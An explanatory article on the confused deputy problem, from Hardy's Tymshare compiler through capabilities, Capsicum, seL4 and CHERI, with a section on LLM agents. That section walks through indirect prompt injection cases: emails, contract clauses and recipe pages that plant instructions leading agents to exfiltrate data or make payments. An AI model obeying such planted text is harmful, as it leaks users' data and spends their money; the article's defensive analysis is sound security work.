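# The Confused Deputy Problem: Tracking Who Asked and Controlling What Privileged Software Does

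## What a confused deputy is

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone manipulates into using its own authority for a party who lacks that authority or has no right to direct the program. A deputy is any program that acts for others while holding rights they may not have, such as a compiler on a shared computer, a web server, or an AI assistant with access to a mailbox. Nothing has to malfunction for damage to occur, because the program follows its code and has the permissions that the operating system checks for.

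The name dates from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. It tells what Hardy called a "nearly true story" about events about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare's operating system protected files much as Unix does. A compiler, which translates source code into something the machine can run, was stored in a directory called SYSX. Customers could run it and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features customers used and wrote them to (SYSX)STAT, a file name built into its code. So that the compiler could write to that file whichever customer ran it, Tymshare marked the program with a "home files license", which let it write any file in its own directory.

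SYSX also held the system's billing records, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing, which the operating system did because the compiler had its license. The debugging output overwrote the billing data, and Tymshare lost the data. Hardy leaves open whether the customer meant harm, and the analysis does not depend on it.

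Checking output file names in the compiler would have required a program meant for translating code to keep track of other people's files and rights. The compiler could have refused any file outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have refused names in SYSX, but that name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the output code, and someone with proper access to the directory might have had a legitimate reason to write there. Refusing only (SYSX)BILL would have protected one of several sensitive files, and someone would have had to revise the compiler each time a new one appeared.

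The output code was correct when it was written and became wrong when Tymshare added the license, though nobody had edited the code. Hardy points out that someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file to notice the problem, and even then the right change was unclear. Changing the operating system's rule for opening files also caused problems. Each clause that permitted a new category of access created holes in programs that had been secure, and each restriction broke programs that had worked. The last time Hardy wrote the rule down, it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

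Tymshare then added a system call (a request that a program makes to the operating system) to "switch hats", which let the compiler select one of its two authorities before opening a file. It could use its license for statistics and the customer's rights for debugging output. A request to open (SYSX)BILL under the customer's rights would then fail. This fixed the compiler but did not generalise, because some applications soon needed more than two authorities, the system had kinds of authority that did not involve files, and the modifications spread through the system.

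Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler "serves two masters". It got some of its authority from the customer who ran it and the rest from its license. The programmers knew which authority each job required, but the system gave them no way to specify it. A request to open a file contained the file's name but not which authority it relied on, so the system allowed the request if either authority permitted it. Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and permits its holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability instead of a file name.

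He also mentions a companion problem, the Trojan horse. A customer who runs a compiler lends it their own rights, which a malicious compiler could abuse. With a confused deputy, the customer abuses the program's rights instead.

### The vocabulary of access control

A principal is a user, program or organisation to which a system assigns rights. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), also call a principal the unit of accountability. A permission allows one particular form of access, such as reading a file. Authority is broader and covers everything a program or person can cause to happen, directly or through other programs. The Tymshare customer had no permission to write (SYSX)BILL but could get the compiler to destroy it, so an auditor who checked only permissions would have missed the customer's authority over the file.

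An access-control list belongs to a resource and names the principals that may use it. In a table with a row for every principal and a column for every resource, each list is a column. Hardy left it as an exercise to show that access lists do not solve his problem. If each file in SYSX had its own list, the list for (SYSX)BILL would omit the compiler, and the customer's request would fail. But the list for (SYSX)STAT must include the compiler, which records statistics there, so a customer who names that file as the destination for debugging output still gets the compiler to overwrite the statistics. Tymshare could have required both the customer and the compiler to be on the list, but then the compiler could not record statistics when an ordinary customer ran it.

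The confusion is possible because of ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. The Unix function open() works like this. The caller supplies a file name but no credential, and the request succeeds or fails according to the rights of the running program. One party can therefore name a resource that the deputy opens with another party's authorisation. Separate credentials help only if the program keeps track of what each one is for. A deputy that tries every credential until one works can be confused in the same way as Hardy's compiler.

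A side effect is a change outside the program, such as a payment, a sent message or an overwritten file. Most of the harms described in the literature on deputies are side effects or disclosures of data that the requester could not have read directly.

Two design principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's paper come up in nearly every proposed defence. Least privilege means that each program runs with only the rights its task requires. Complete mediation means that every access to a protected resource is checked. The home files license violated least privilege because it covered a whole directory when the compiler needed one file. A narrower license would have saved the billing data, but as the exercise above shows, the compiler could still have been confused, and a customer would only have had less to destroy. Complete mediation did not help. The operating system checked the request to open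 (SYSX)BILL and allowed it, because the check tested whether the compiler could write there, not whether the customer could.

### From the compiler to the AI agent

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools. The model only produces text, so to do anything else it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The runtime, the ordinary software around the model, executes the call with whatever credentials it holds and returns the result as text for the model to read.

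Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one turn of this loop as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $f$ is the model, $p$ is the user's prompt, $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ is the record of earlier actions and their results, and $M_t$ is the memory the agent keeps between tasks. The tilde means the model samples the action from a probability distribution, so the same input can produce different actions. The user's request, the results of earlier tool calls and the stored memory are all inputs to the same function.

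When a manager asks an agent to summarise the day's customer emails, the model produces a call to read the inbox, the runtime executes it, and the messages are added to the text that the model reads next. If one of them contains an instruction to email all customer data to an outside address, the model may produce a call to send that email. The runtime then receives a well-formed request from the agent it serves and carries it out. This attack is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker, without direct access to the agent, plants instructions in material that it reads while doing someone else's task.

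In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why this is hard to fix. Databases once had a similar weakness that let attackers type commands into web forms and have the database run them. Parameterised queries solved this, because the database engine never interprets a parameter as a command. A language model has no comparable boundary between instructions and data, because it predicts the next token (roughly, the next piece of a word) from all the text so far. He therefore calls such models "inherently confusable" deputies, and expects developers can reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks but may never eliminate them.

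The parallel with Tymshare is close. The agent is the deputy, the runtime's credentials correspond to the home files license, and the sentence in the email corresponds to the file name. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the main differences. The agent's decision is probabilistic and depends on the prompt. Its authority comes from a chain of people, operators, runtimes, subagents and services instead of a single license. The hostile request arrives inside a document or an email, whereas the compiler received its file name through an explicit parameter. Attacks have also become easier. *Silent Egress* (2026), which covers web pages that induce agents to leak data, notes that the attacker doesn't need to know specific programming interfaces or parameter formats. Tymshare's customer had to learn the exact name of the billing file, but an attacker can now write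 an email in plain English and leave the model to construct the call.

### Two meanings of the term

Writers on AI agents use "confused deputy" for two situations, and the remedies differ.

Siu and colleagues reserve the term for a user who lacks a permission that the agent has. They represent permissions as a set $R$ of pairs, where $(a, b) \in R$ means that $a$ may access or influence $b$. An agent that accesses some target is a confused deputy when

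$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R$$

with $s_{user}$ standing for the authenticated user who started the task. In their example, an employee types "show me all employee salaries". The employee has no access to the human-resources database. The agent does, because it also performs administrative tasks, and if it runs the query the employee gets the salaries. There is no injected text in this story, and nobody impersonates anyone. The employee logged in properly and simply asked.

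The same thing can happen between two agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which an agent without a permission sends a request to an agent that has it, and the second agent treats the request as a sanctioned instruction. According to the paper, language models are especially prone to this because their training does not generally teach them to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

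Hardy's compiler satisfies the condition when it overwrites the billing file. Unfortunately it also satisfies the condition every time it records statistics, since the customer may not write (SYSX)STAT and the compiler may. Read literally, the formula forbids a deputy from doing anything its user could not do, which is often the reason for having a deputy. It needs a further clause about whose request the access serves. That is the request origin, the principal on whose behalf a request is made, and it is exactly what a Tymshare request to open a file left out. (Researchers have since defined formally what it means for a system to be free of confused-deputy attacks.)

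Other writers apply the term to the case of the manager with the poisoned inbox, who has every permission involved. There, a third party's text steers authority that the user legitimately gave the agent. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, define a confused deputy as an agent whose authorisation is used in a way nobody intended. *DelegateGuard* (2026) defines it the same way and gives the example of a confidential contract in which a malicious clause tells the agent to send all restrictive covenants to an outside address before formatting the document. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes the agent as using the user's privileges, so that a manipulation that once produced incorrect text now produces incorrect actions.

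The inbox case does not meet Siu and colleagues' condition for a confused deputy. The manager is allowed to read the customer data and to send email, so a check on its permissions passes at each step. They classify the case as indirect prompt injection, which requires that an unauthenticated source supplied the instruction and that the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. They require both because useful agents follow some outside instructions. For example, a user who tells an agent to follow a recipe from a website wants it to follow the instruction "bake at 350°F", no matter who wrote the page.

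The paper that proposes this test contains a case that the test handles badly. A user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients, and the recipe page includes the text "use payment method ending in 9876". The paper's formal definition of a secure action allows an outside instruction whenever the action serves the user's task. Paying by card serves the task of ordering ingredients, so the definition permits this purchase. The accompanying discussion calls it a violation because only the user should choose which card to use. The discussion is surely right, since an outsider named a resource and someone else's authority gave access to it, as happened with the billing file.

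The two meanings seem closer than *Silent Egress* suggests. It says that in the classical problem it is unclear which principal the deputy serves, while with an agent it is unclear what the principal intended. But an agent that cannot separate a user's request to fetch a page from the instructions on the page also cannot tell whom it is serving. The formal condition also holds if the email's author takes the place of Hardy's customer, because the attacker is not allowed to read the customer data and the agent is. The practical difference is that the runtime has a record of the manager's request and usually no record that anyone else made one.

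### Which defences fit which case

When the user lacks permission for a request, ordinary access control can block it, provided that it checks the user's rights rather than the deputy's. The system passes the user's identity to the database and checks the user's permission there, outside the model, so the salary query fails however the model behaves. This is harder with deputies like the compiler, which need their own rights for some jobs and the user's for others, and with chains of agents that lose the user's identity or limits.

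*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a case in which a user authorises an orchestrator, an agent that hands out subtasks, to summarise invoices from an inbox. One message contains text that asks for a payment. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance subagent without the read-only limit, and the payment tool receives a valid credential and executes the call. The tool can authenticate its caller but cannot determine that the request originated in a stranger's email. Preserving the read-only limit would have stopped the payment, even with the injected text still in the message.

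Checking the user's permission does not help the manager with the poisoned inbox. Least privilege helps if developers apply it to the task as well as the user. For example, an agent that only summarises email does not need a tool for sending it. The system also needs either provenance, a record of which sources contributed to a request, or a component outside the model that checks each proposed action before it takes effect, which *DelegateGuard* summarises as "the model proposes, the runtime disposes".

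Some evidence suggests that checks tied to the task work better than attempts to mark untrusted text for the model. Siu and colleagues cite results from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection against agents. A tool filter cut the success rate of targeted attacks by 88% relative to no defence, and a detector of injected prompts cut it by 86%, while putting delimiters around outside text or repeating the user's prompt cut it by 28% at most. However, the detector also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

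David C recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party, a rule that came out of an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. This turns the poisoned inbox into the salary case, because the email's author becomes the principal whose permissions count. A stranger has no right to send the company's customer data anywhere, so an ordinary permission check refuses the call. The restriction is considerable, since an agent that has read a stranger's email can no longer use the company's tools to answer it, even when the user wants it to.

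Dantuluri and Sundi propose judging these designs by whether the agent stays within the authority explicitly delegated to it even if an attacker controls everything the model outputs. They applied this standard to three popular frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and to the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. In their assessment, none of the four prevents a confused deputy in its default configuration. They ran an attack scenario only on LangGraph, using a scripted agent in place of a model, and judged the others from code or specifications. They also work for a company that sells a product in this area. Still, the finding is unsurprising, because none of the frameworks is presented as an authorisation system.

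The standard works well for catching agents that exceed their limits, but it is less useful for catching misuse within them. If an agent is authorized to pay invoices and a fraudulent email tricks it into paying the wrong supplier, it has not exceeded its delegated authority unless the delegation also specified whom to pay.

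## How capabilities join naming a resource to permission to use it

At Tymshare, the customer supplied the file name and the compiler's license supplied the permission to write. Hardy saw it as a sign of poor design that the system needed one mechanism to tell the compiler which file to write and another to authorise the write. A capability both names the file and authorises the write, so a customer can direct the compiler only to files the customer could already use.

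### The compiler with capabilities

In Hardy's redesign, Tymshare installs the compiler with a single capability, which lets it write to (SYSX)STAT. The compiler no longer has the home files license, so it cannot access the rest of the directory. A customer who wants debugging output starts the compiler and passes it a capability for one of their own files. The compiler uses the customer's capability to write the debugging output and its own to write the statistics. It never handles a file name, and the operating system has no access list to check, because each capability both identifies a file and grants permission to use it.

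Suppose the customer tries again to send the debugging output to (SYSX)BILL. They know the file's name, but the compiler expects a capability and can't turn a name into one. The customer doesn't have a capability for the billing file, so they can't pass one. Capabilities also protect the statistics file, which access lists could not do. The compiler can write to that file, but the customer can't tell it to put debugging output there.

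The programmers can still make mistakes. If they send the debugging output to the statistics capability, the compiler will damage the statistics. However, they can find that error by reading the compiler's code, and no customer can trigger it by choosing a particular argument.

### Open files in Unix

Unix file descriptors are close to capabilities. When a process (a running program) opens a file, it gets a small integer, the file descriptor, which it then uses to refer to the file. The number only has meaning in the process's own table of open files, so a process can't reach any other file by guessing numbers. A process can pass its descriptors to programs it starts or send them to other running programs.

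Here are two ways to run an imaginary Unix version of the compiler:

```
compile prog.f --debug /sysx/bill    # the compiler opens the file
compile prog.f 3> /sysx/bill         # the customer's shell opens the file
```

In the first case, which is the Tymshare attack, the compiler passes the name to open(), and the system checks the compiler's rights. In the second, the shell, the program that reads the customer's commands, tries to open the file with the customer's rights. The customer may not write to the billing file, so the command fails before the compiler starts. If the customer names a file of their own, the shell opens it and starts the compiler with the file already open as descriptor 3.

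Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) applies the idea to a word processor. When a user picks a document in a file dialog, the operating system normally gives the word processor a path name, and the word processor opens the file using the user's full rights. The dialog could give it the opened file instead. The user would pick documents the same way as before, but the word processor would no longer need access to all the user's other files.

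File descriptors fall short of capabilities in a few ways. Running programs send descriptors to each other over a Unix socket, and Miller and colleagues point out that an access list controls that socket. Watson, Anderson and colleagues note in *Capsicum* (2010) that a descriptor also gives broad rights, and even one opened only for reading lets its holder change the file's permissions. Most importantly for the compiler, a program that receives a descriptor can still call open() on any name. If the compiler has another option that accepts a file name, the customer can attack through that option.

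### The object-capability rules

The object-capability model removes these gaps by making references the only way to reach anything. It goes back to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. A system consists of objects, which are pieces of code with their own private data, and a reference to an object is the capability to use it. Objects interact only by sending messages along references. An object can obtain a reference in four ways:

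- Initial conditions: the object already had the reference when the system started. The object that manages the disk has to get its access to the hardware this way.
- Parenthood: an object that creates another object receives the only reference to it. If the compiler creates a temporary file, it can use that file and nobody else can.
- Endowment: an object can give some of its own references to an object it creates. An installer that holds a reference to (SYSX)STAT can build it into the compiler.
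- Introduction: an object with references to two others can send one of them a reference to the other. The customer's program has references to the compiler and to the output file, so it can pass the file to the compiler.

A program cannot get a reference to a resource just by knowing its name or by running as a particular user. An analyst can therefore find everything a program could ever reach by drawing the references as a graph and following them. If no path connects two groups of objects, no sequence of messages will create one.

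A programming language can enforce these rules if programs cannot forge references or read each other's private data. Habitat Chronicles contrasts C++, where programmers can convert any integer into a pointer, with Java, where they cannot. Ordinary Java still breaks the capability model, because any code can import a standard class that opens files by name. Joe-E, a restricted version of Java, closes such loopholes.

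### Narrowing and taking back access

A capability often permits more than its recipient needs. The holder can put a small object in front of it and share only a reference to that object. The following pseudocode gives a compiler temporary permission to add text to a file:

```
function append_only(file):
    return object with
        append(text):  file.append(text)

function revocable(target):
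    forwarder = object with
        append(text):
            if target is empty: refuse
            target.append(text)
    revoker = object with
        revoke():  target = empty
    return forwarder, revoker

narrow = append_only(debug_file)
lent, control = revocable(narrow)
compiler.run(source, lent)
control.revoke()
```

The first function returns an object that offers one operation, so the compiler cannot read, shorten or delete the file. The second returns two objects, a forwarder and a revoker, that share a variable. The customer lends the compiler the forwarder and keeps the revoker. When the compilation ends, the customer calls revoke(), which empties the variable. The compiler still has its reference to the forwarder, but the forwarder can no longer reach the file. If the compiler gave a copy of the reference to another program, that copy stops working too. Miller and colleagues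 trace this design to a 1974 thesis by David Redell.

Tymshare could have given the compiler an append-only capability for its statistics file. A faulty compiler could then have added nonsense but not erased earlier records. Wrappers can also impose an expiry date or limit the number of uses. Signed tokens with restrictions can serve a similar purpose between machines.

A wrapper is itself a deputy, since it has full access to the file and acts for someone with less. Its advantage over the compiler is that it is only a few lines long and holds a single capability. But if a wrapper holds a capability for a whole directory and accepts a file name from its caller, it has the same problem Hardy described.

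### The argument of *Capability Myths Demolished*

Miller and colleagues wrote their paper to dispute three beliefs they considered common among computer scientists: that access lists and capabilities are formally equivalent, that capability systems cannot confine authority, and that nobody can revoke access given by a capability.

The belief that access lists and capabilities are equivalent comes from picturing permissions as a table with a row for each principal and a column for each resource. Access lists store the columns and capability systems store the rows, so both seem to record the same facts. The paper argues that the table is a snapshot, which leaves out how permissions change and how a program refers to a resource. An access list is kept with the file and points to principals, so a program that wants the file must refer to it separately, such as by a file name that anyone can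 type. A capability points from the program to the file, so it can also serve as the program's reference to the file.

This difference underlies a property called "no designation without authority": whoever can refer to a resource also has the authority that the reference carries. Access-list systems cannot have this property. A weaker property, "no ambient authority", requires a program to select the authority it uses. The stronger property implies the weaker one, because a program that picks a reference has also picked an authority. The reverse does not hold, since someone with a ring of keys has to choose a key but can still point to a door they have no key for.

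According to the paper, avoiding confusion is hopeless without the weaker property and easiest with the stronger one. Tymshare's "switch hats" call provided only the weaker property. File names stayed separate from permissions, so the programmers had to choose the correct hat before every request to open a file. With capabilities, the customer's reference carries the correct authority.

Some of the paper's other contrasts are less fundamental. For example, it argues that capability systems can give each running program its own rights, while access-list systems assign rights to whole user accounts. The paper acknowledges that this describes access lists in practice, and that Butler Lampson's original presentation of the table allowed for finer divisions. Phone operating systems now commonly treat each app as a separate principal. This reduces the damage a confused app can do, but an app that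 opens files by name for someone else can still be confused.

### Revocation, confinement and auditing

In 2001, Ajay Chander, Drew Dean and John Mitchell wrote that revocation is infeasible in systems that treat capabilities as unforgeable references. Miller and colleagues concede that nobody can take a capability away from a program that holds it, but say the owner can make it useless if it points to a forwarder instead of directly to the resource. This works only if the owner plans ahead, because someone who has handed out a direct reference to a file cannot add a forwarder afterwards. Access lists don't require this planning, since the owner can delete an entry at any time.

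The best-known argument about confinement is an attack that W. E. Boebert described in 1984. He imagined a system with two levels of secrecy. High-level programs may read low-level data but may not write to it, so that secrets don't leak downwards. A low-level program has a capability to write to a low-level area of memory, and it stores a copy of that capability there. A high-level program reads the area, obtains the capability and uses it to write secrets where low-level programs can read them.

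The attack works only if capabilities can travel wherever data can. Miller and colleagues reply that most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so permission to read data from an area does not include permission to take capabilities out of it. Boebert's result does hold for systems in which a capability is only a string of bits, unless their designers add further protection. Miller and colleagues also cite a formal proof from 2000 that the design of EROS, a capability operating system, can confine programs.

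Dan Wallach and colleagues objected in 1997 that two programs able to exchange references can share their capabilities without the system's involvement. This is true, but whoever assembles the system decides which programs can communicate, and an object with no connection to the outside cannot leak a capability there. When communication is allowed, a program can also misuse a capability on an outsider's behalf without handing it over, which is one of the attacks that capabilities don't prevent.

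One objection to capabilities is that they are hard to audit, because a capability works for whoever holds it and a file's owner therefore cannot know who has access. Habitat Chronicles accepts this but argues that access lists only seem to do better, because people share passwords. If an assistant uses a manager's password to open the manager's calendar, the records show the manager logging in, and the assistant can also open everything else the password protects. With capabilities, the manager could lend access to the calendar alone, through a wrapper that records who received it and why.

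The reply is fair about passwords, though its evidence comes from the writer's own experience of offices. A logging wrapper helps only when people use it. An access list at least gives an auditor a starting point, while in a capability system the auditor has to trace references through every program that might hold one.

### What working systems enforce, and at what cost

Capsicum adds capabilities to FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system that has included it since version 9.0. After a process calls cap_enter(), it cannot open files by path name or use other system-wide names. It cannot undo this restriction, and any process it starts inherits it. The process keeps the descriptors it already has and can receive more. A descriptor can also carry a list of permitted operations, drawn from about 60 rights, and a capability made from another can have only the same rights or fewer. With a capability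 for the directory /lib, a process can open libc.so.7 inside it but not ../etc/passwd.

Watson and colleagues put tcpdump, a program that displays network traffic, into this mode by adding two lines. The code for looking up host names then failed because it tried to open a configuration file after the switch, so they moved the lookups to a separate service. The compression program gzip needed 409 extra lines, about 16% of its source code. One part of the new gzip opens the files and passes the descriptors to a restricted part that does the compression. This split added about 2.4 milliseconds to each run, and once files reached about 512 kilobytes, the running times of the two versions differed by less than 5%.

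This division protects the user if a malicious file exploits a bug in the compression code. It would not have saved Tymshare's billing data. If the programmers had split the compiler the same way, the part that opens files would still have accepted the name (SYSX)BILL and opened that file under the license. To prevent the confusion, the customer's side has to open the file.

seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating system core that leaves most services to ordinary programs, and it controls access through capabilities. Its developers have written machine-checked proofs about it. *seL4 enforces integrity* proves that programs cannot change information without authority to write it, and sets an upper bound on how authority can change. Other proofs establish that the kernel's code matches its specification. The seL4 project reports no such mismatch in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code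 since it completed that proof in 2009, although it has found defects in unverified parts.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts that must be correct for the proofs to hold, including the hardware, about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The proofs also assume that devices that write directly to memory do not misbehave, and the confidentiality proof does not cover leaks through timing. Whoever sets up the system must also distribute the capabilities properly, since two programs with write access to each other are not isolated.

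The proofs also don't cover whether a program uses its capabilities properly. For example, a compiler on seL4 might hold capabilities for both the statistics file and the billing file, accept a file name from the customer, and look up the matching capability in its own table. A customer who types the name of the billing file would then cause the compiler to overwrite it. The kernel correctly allows the write because the compiler has the authority, so the write doesn't contradict any of the theorems.

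CHERI builds capabilities into the processor, where they replace pointers, the numbers programs use to refer to locations in memory. According to *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026), 128 bits hold an address, the limits of the accessible area and the permitted operations, and one further bit marks the capability as valid. If a program overwrites a capability with ordinary data, the processor clears the validity bit. A library that receives a capability for a 100-byte buffer therefore cannot use it to write to byte 101.

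CHERI's capabilities refer to memory, not files, so a compiler on CHERI hardware that uses its own permissions to open a file named by a customer has the same confused deputy problem as Hardy's. CHERI can also divide one process into compartments with separate access to memory, but *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this isolation depends on the surrounding software not leaking capabilities.

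How much capabilities slow programs down depends heavily on the processor design. On Morello, Arm's prototype, CTSRD-CHERI's *Initial results* gives an average slowdown of 28.01% on a standard set of benchmarks. Changing how the software makes jumps reduced this to 14.97%. Two changes to the hardware design, which the researchers tested on reprogrammable chips, reduced it to 7.40% and then 5.70%. These last two figures suggest what a later processor could achieve, since the prototype itself doesn't have the hardware changes.

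### Why most software still has ambient authority

Miller and colleagues partly blame the myths, which researchers had cited as reasons to avoid capabilities. Experience with Capsicum suggests a more practical obstacle. Programs, scripts and configuration files pass path names to each other, and libraries open files whenever they need them, so a programmer who removes access by name has to find every place that relied on it.

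Watson and colleagues say the largest problem with Capsicum and similar approaches is that they are difficult to program with. Splitting a program into parts that exchange messages makes it harder to write and debug. Their modified gzip at first ran faster than the original, and they didn't understand why until they found that the chosen compression level was never passed to the restricted part, which therefore used the wrong algorithm. The build process had given no warning of the mistake.

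Hardy thought capabilities should be the foundation of a system, because some systems that added them to older mechanisms got the disadvantages of both. His colleagues had feared that capabilities would fill the computer's storage, but he reported that their capability systems usually turned out smaller than comparable ones with access lists. He gave no measurements, and he was an architect at the company that made KeyKOS, one of those systems. Even if he was right, a new foundation does little for people whose existing programs won't run on it. Capsicum lets developers convert one program at a time, but every unconverted program keeps all of its user's rights.

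CHERI also requires new hardware. OSnews' *CheriBSD* reports that CheriBSD, a version of FreeBSD for CHERI machines, has about 10,000 ready-made packages that use CHERI's memory protection and more than 260,000 that do not. Small devices may adopt CHERI sooner, since their makers often control all the software and have fewer old programs to support. OpenTitan (2026), an open-source project for security chips, plans to support CHERI in its next design, Earl Grey 2. Support will be optional so that customers can keep using certified software unchanged.

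## A formal account of what capabilities cannot prevent

Even if every program used capabilities, some confused deputy attacks would remain possible. Miller and colleagues had argued that confusion is easiest to avoid when nobody can refer to a resource without having authority over it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, read this and similar work as suggesting that such a system prevents confusion altogether. To test that claim, they wrote what they believed was the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks. They then proved that capabilities prevent the attack on Hardy's compiler but do not prevent several others.

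### A small language with room for an attacker

The proofs concern a small language whose programs can read and write memory, choose between two branches and repeat a loop. Each memory location belongs to a principal. Principals are ordered by authority, and each may write to its own locations and to those of any principal below it. The main examples need only two principals, an attacker at the bottom and a deputy at the top.

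In the formal language, a program consists of blocks that run one after another, each with the authority of one principal. The attacker can fill one empty block with any code, which then runs with the attacker's authority. Later blocks belong to the deputy and may read what the attacker wrote. Any code may read a location for which it holds a read capability. The analysis covers only unauthorised writing, not leaks of secret data.

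Code needs a write capability for a location to write to it. Rajani and colleagues run the same programs under two sets of rules. Under the access-control rules, code may hold any capability, and the system checks at each write whether the block of code has authority over the location's owner. Under the capability rules, the system checks earlier, each time code computes a value. If the value is a write capability that the block would have no right to use, the system halts the program.

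Suppose a block may write to location A but not to location B, and it tries to store a capability for B in A. The access-control rules permit this because the block writes only to A, but the capability rules forbid it because the block would first have to hold a capability for B. Access control permits every step that the capability rules permit, and this example shows that it also permits others. The two systems are therefore not equivalent, which supports Miller and colleagues' informal argument.

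Both sets of rules stop the attacker's own code from writing to a location above its authority. But the deputy's code may write there, so security depends on how much the attacker can achieve through the deputy.

### The definition

Rajani and colleagues start with a set of locations that the attacker wants to change. A program is free from confused deputy attacks if, for each of these locations, at least one of two conditions holds:

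- No adversary control: the location ends up with the same value whatever code the attacker inserts.
- Direct adversary write: the attacker could have put the final value there without the deputy's help.

To put this in symbols, let $F_c(r)$ be the value in location $r$ after the whole program runs with the attacker's code $c$. Let $A_c(r)$ be the value after $c$ runs by itself with the attacker's authority. Both runs start from the same memory. For every $c$ and every $r$ that interests the attacker, the definition requires

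$$\big(\forall c' : F_{c'}(r) = F_c(r)\big) \quad \text{or} \quad \big(\exists c'' : A_{c''}(r) = F_c(r)\big)$$

The left side holds when no other code $c'$ would have led to a different value, so the attacker has no influence over the location. The right side holds when some code $c''$ could have produced the same value alone, so the attacker has influence but does not need a deputy to exercise it.

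The definition covers only runs that finish. A system can therefore satisfy it by halting a program before the damage occurs, which is how all the defences below work. A system that halted every program would also satisfy it, so a fair comparison must count the harmless programs each defence blocks.

### Four attacks

The compiler attack looks like this in simplified notation:

```
attacker { any code }
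deputy   { (contents of out) := compile(contents of src) }
```

The deputy expects `out` to hold a capability for the output file and `src` to hold the program to compile. The attacker can write to both, and puts a capability for a protected file in `out`. Under access control, the deputy then overwrites that file. Both conditions fail because the attacker controls the value written there, since different source programs leave different results, and could not have written either result directly.

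Under the capability rules, the attacker must first compute a capability for the protected file, and the system halts the program when the attacker tries to. Any capability the attacker does manage to put in `out` must be for a location the attacker could have written to anyway, so the direct-write condition holds and there is no attack.

In the value attack, the deputy chooses the location and the attacker chooses what goes into it:

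```
attacker { any code }
deputy   { record := contents of form }
```

The attacker may write to `form` but not to `record`. Writing 42 in the form sets the record to 42, and writing 41 sets it to 41. Capabilities don't prevent this, because 42 is an ordinary number and the deputy is entitled to hold a capability for the record. Rajani and colleagues suggest that this could model SQL injection, in which a web server passes hostile input to a database that the attacker cannot write to.

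The model covers more than SQL injection. With parameterised queries, the customer still decides what the database stores, so under the definition, even a correctly written web form fails both conditions if it saves input to a protected record.

In the branch attack, the attacker doesn't supply the value either:

```
attacker { any code }
deputy   { if contents of flag then record := 41 else record := 42 }
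```

The attacker may write to `flag`. If the attacker sets it to true, the deputy writes 41 to the record, and if the attacker sets it to false, the deputy writes 42. The deputy's programmer chose both numbers and the location, but the attacker decides which number the deputy writes.

The stored-capability attack depends on what is in memory when the program starts:

```
attacker { any code }
deputy   { (contents of slot) := contents of form }
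```

Here `slot` already contains a write capability for `record`, perhaps because a privileged program left it there. The attacker is allowed to write to both `slot` and `form`. The attacker's code cannot read the capability from `slot`, because the system would halt the program if it tried, but it doesn't need to. It writes 42 to `form` and leaves `slot` unchanged. The deputy then takes the capability from `slot` and uses it to write 42 to `record`.

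Rajani and colleagues call the compiler attack explicit designation because the deputy gets the capability from the attacker. In the other three attacks, which they call implicit designation, the deputy already has the capability in its code or memory, and the attacker influences how the deputy uses it. Capabilities prevent attacks by explicit designation but not by implicit designation.

The capability rules in this formal account are stricter than those of most real systems, since they check every value against a policy. This strengthens the negative result, because the value and branch attacks would also work in an ordinary object-capability system, which has fewer checks.

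### A disagreement about what counts

People who work on capabilities often use a narrower standard. According to a contributor to the online discussion *Confused deputy*, *Capability Myths Demolished* loosely implies that a deputy is safe if it refers to resources only through capabilities. The contributor calls this a severe restriction that many normal deputies do not meet, though most of them are safe for other reasons. As a rule of thumb, the contributor suggests that a deputy is probably safe if it does not use rights amplification, which means combining capabilities to get access that none of them gives alone.

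The deputy in the value attack passes the narrower test because it refers to the record through its own capability and no one misleads it about which record to write. It fails the broader 2016 definition because the attacker determines the contents. The narrower test is closer to Hardy's story, in which the compiler wrote to the wrong file. But the owner of a corrupted record loses the data either way, and the broader definition makes it possible to compare defences against both kinds of loss.

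Hardy's redesigned compiler fails the broader definition, even though it does exactly what Tymshare wanted. The compiler has a capability for the statistics file, and a customer who cannot write to that file directly can still affect the statistics written there through their source code. Siu and colleagues' formula had the same problem, which the 2016 paper handles through endorsement, described below.

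### When capabilities are enough

A deputy can obtain a capability for a protected location in three ways. The programmer can write it into the deputy's code, as in the value and branch attacks. The deputy can find it in memory, as in the stored-capability attack. Or the attacker can pass it to the deputy, as in the compiler attack, which the capability rules prevent.

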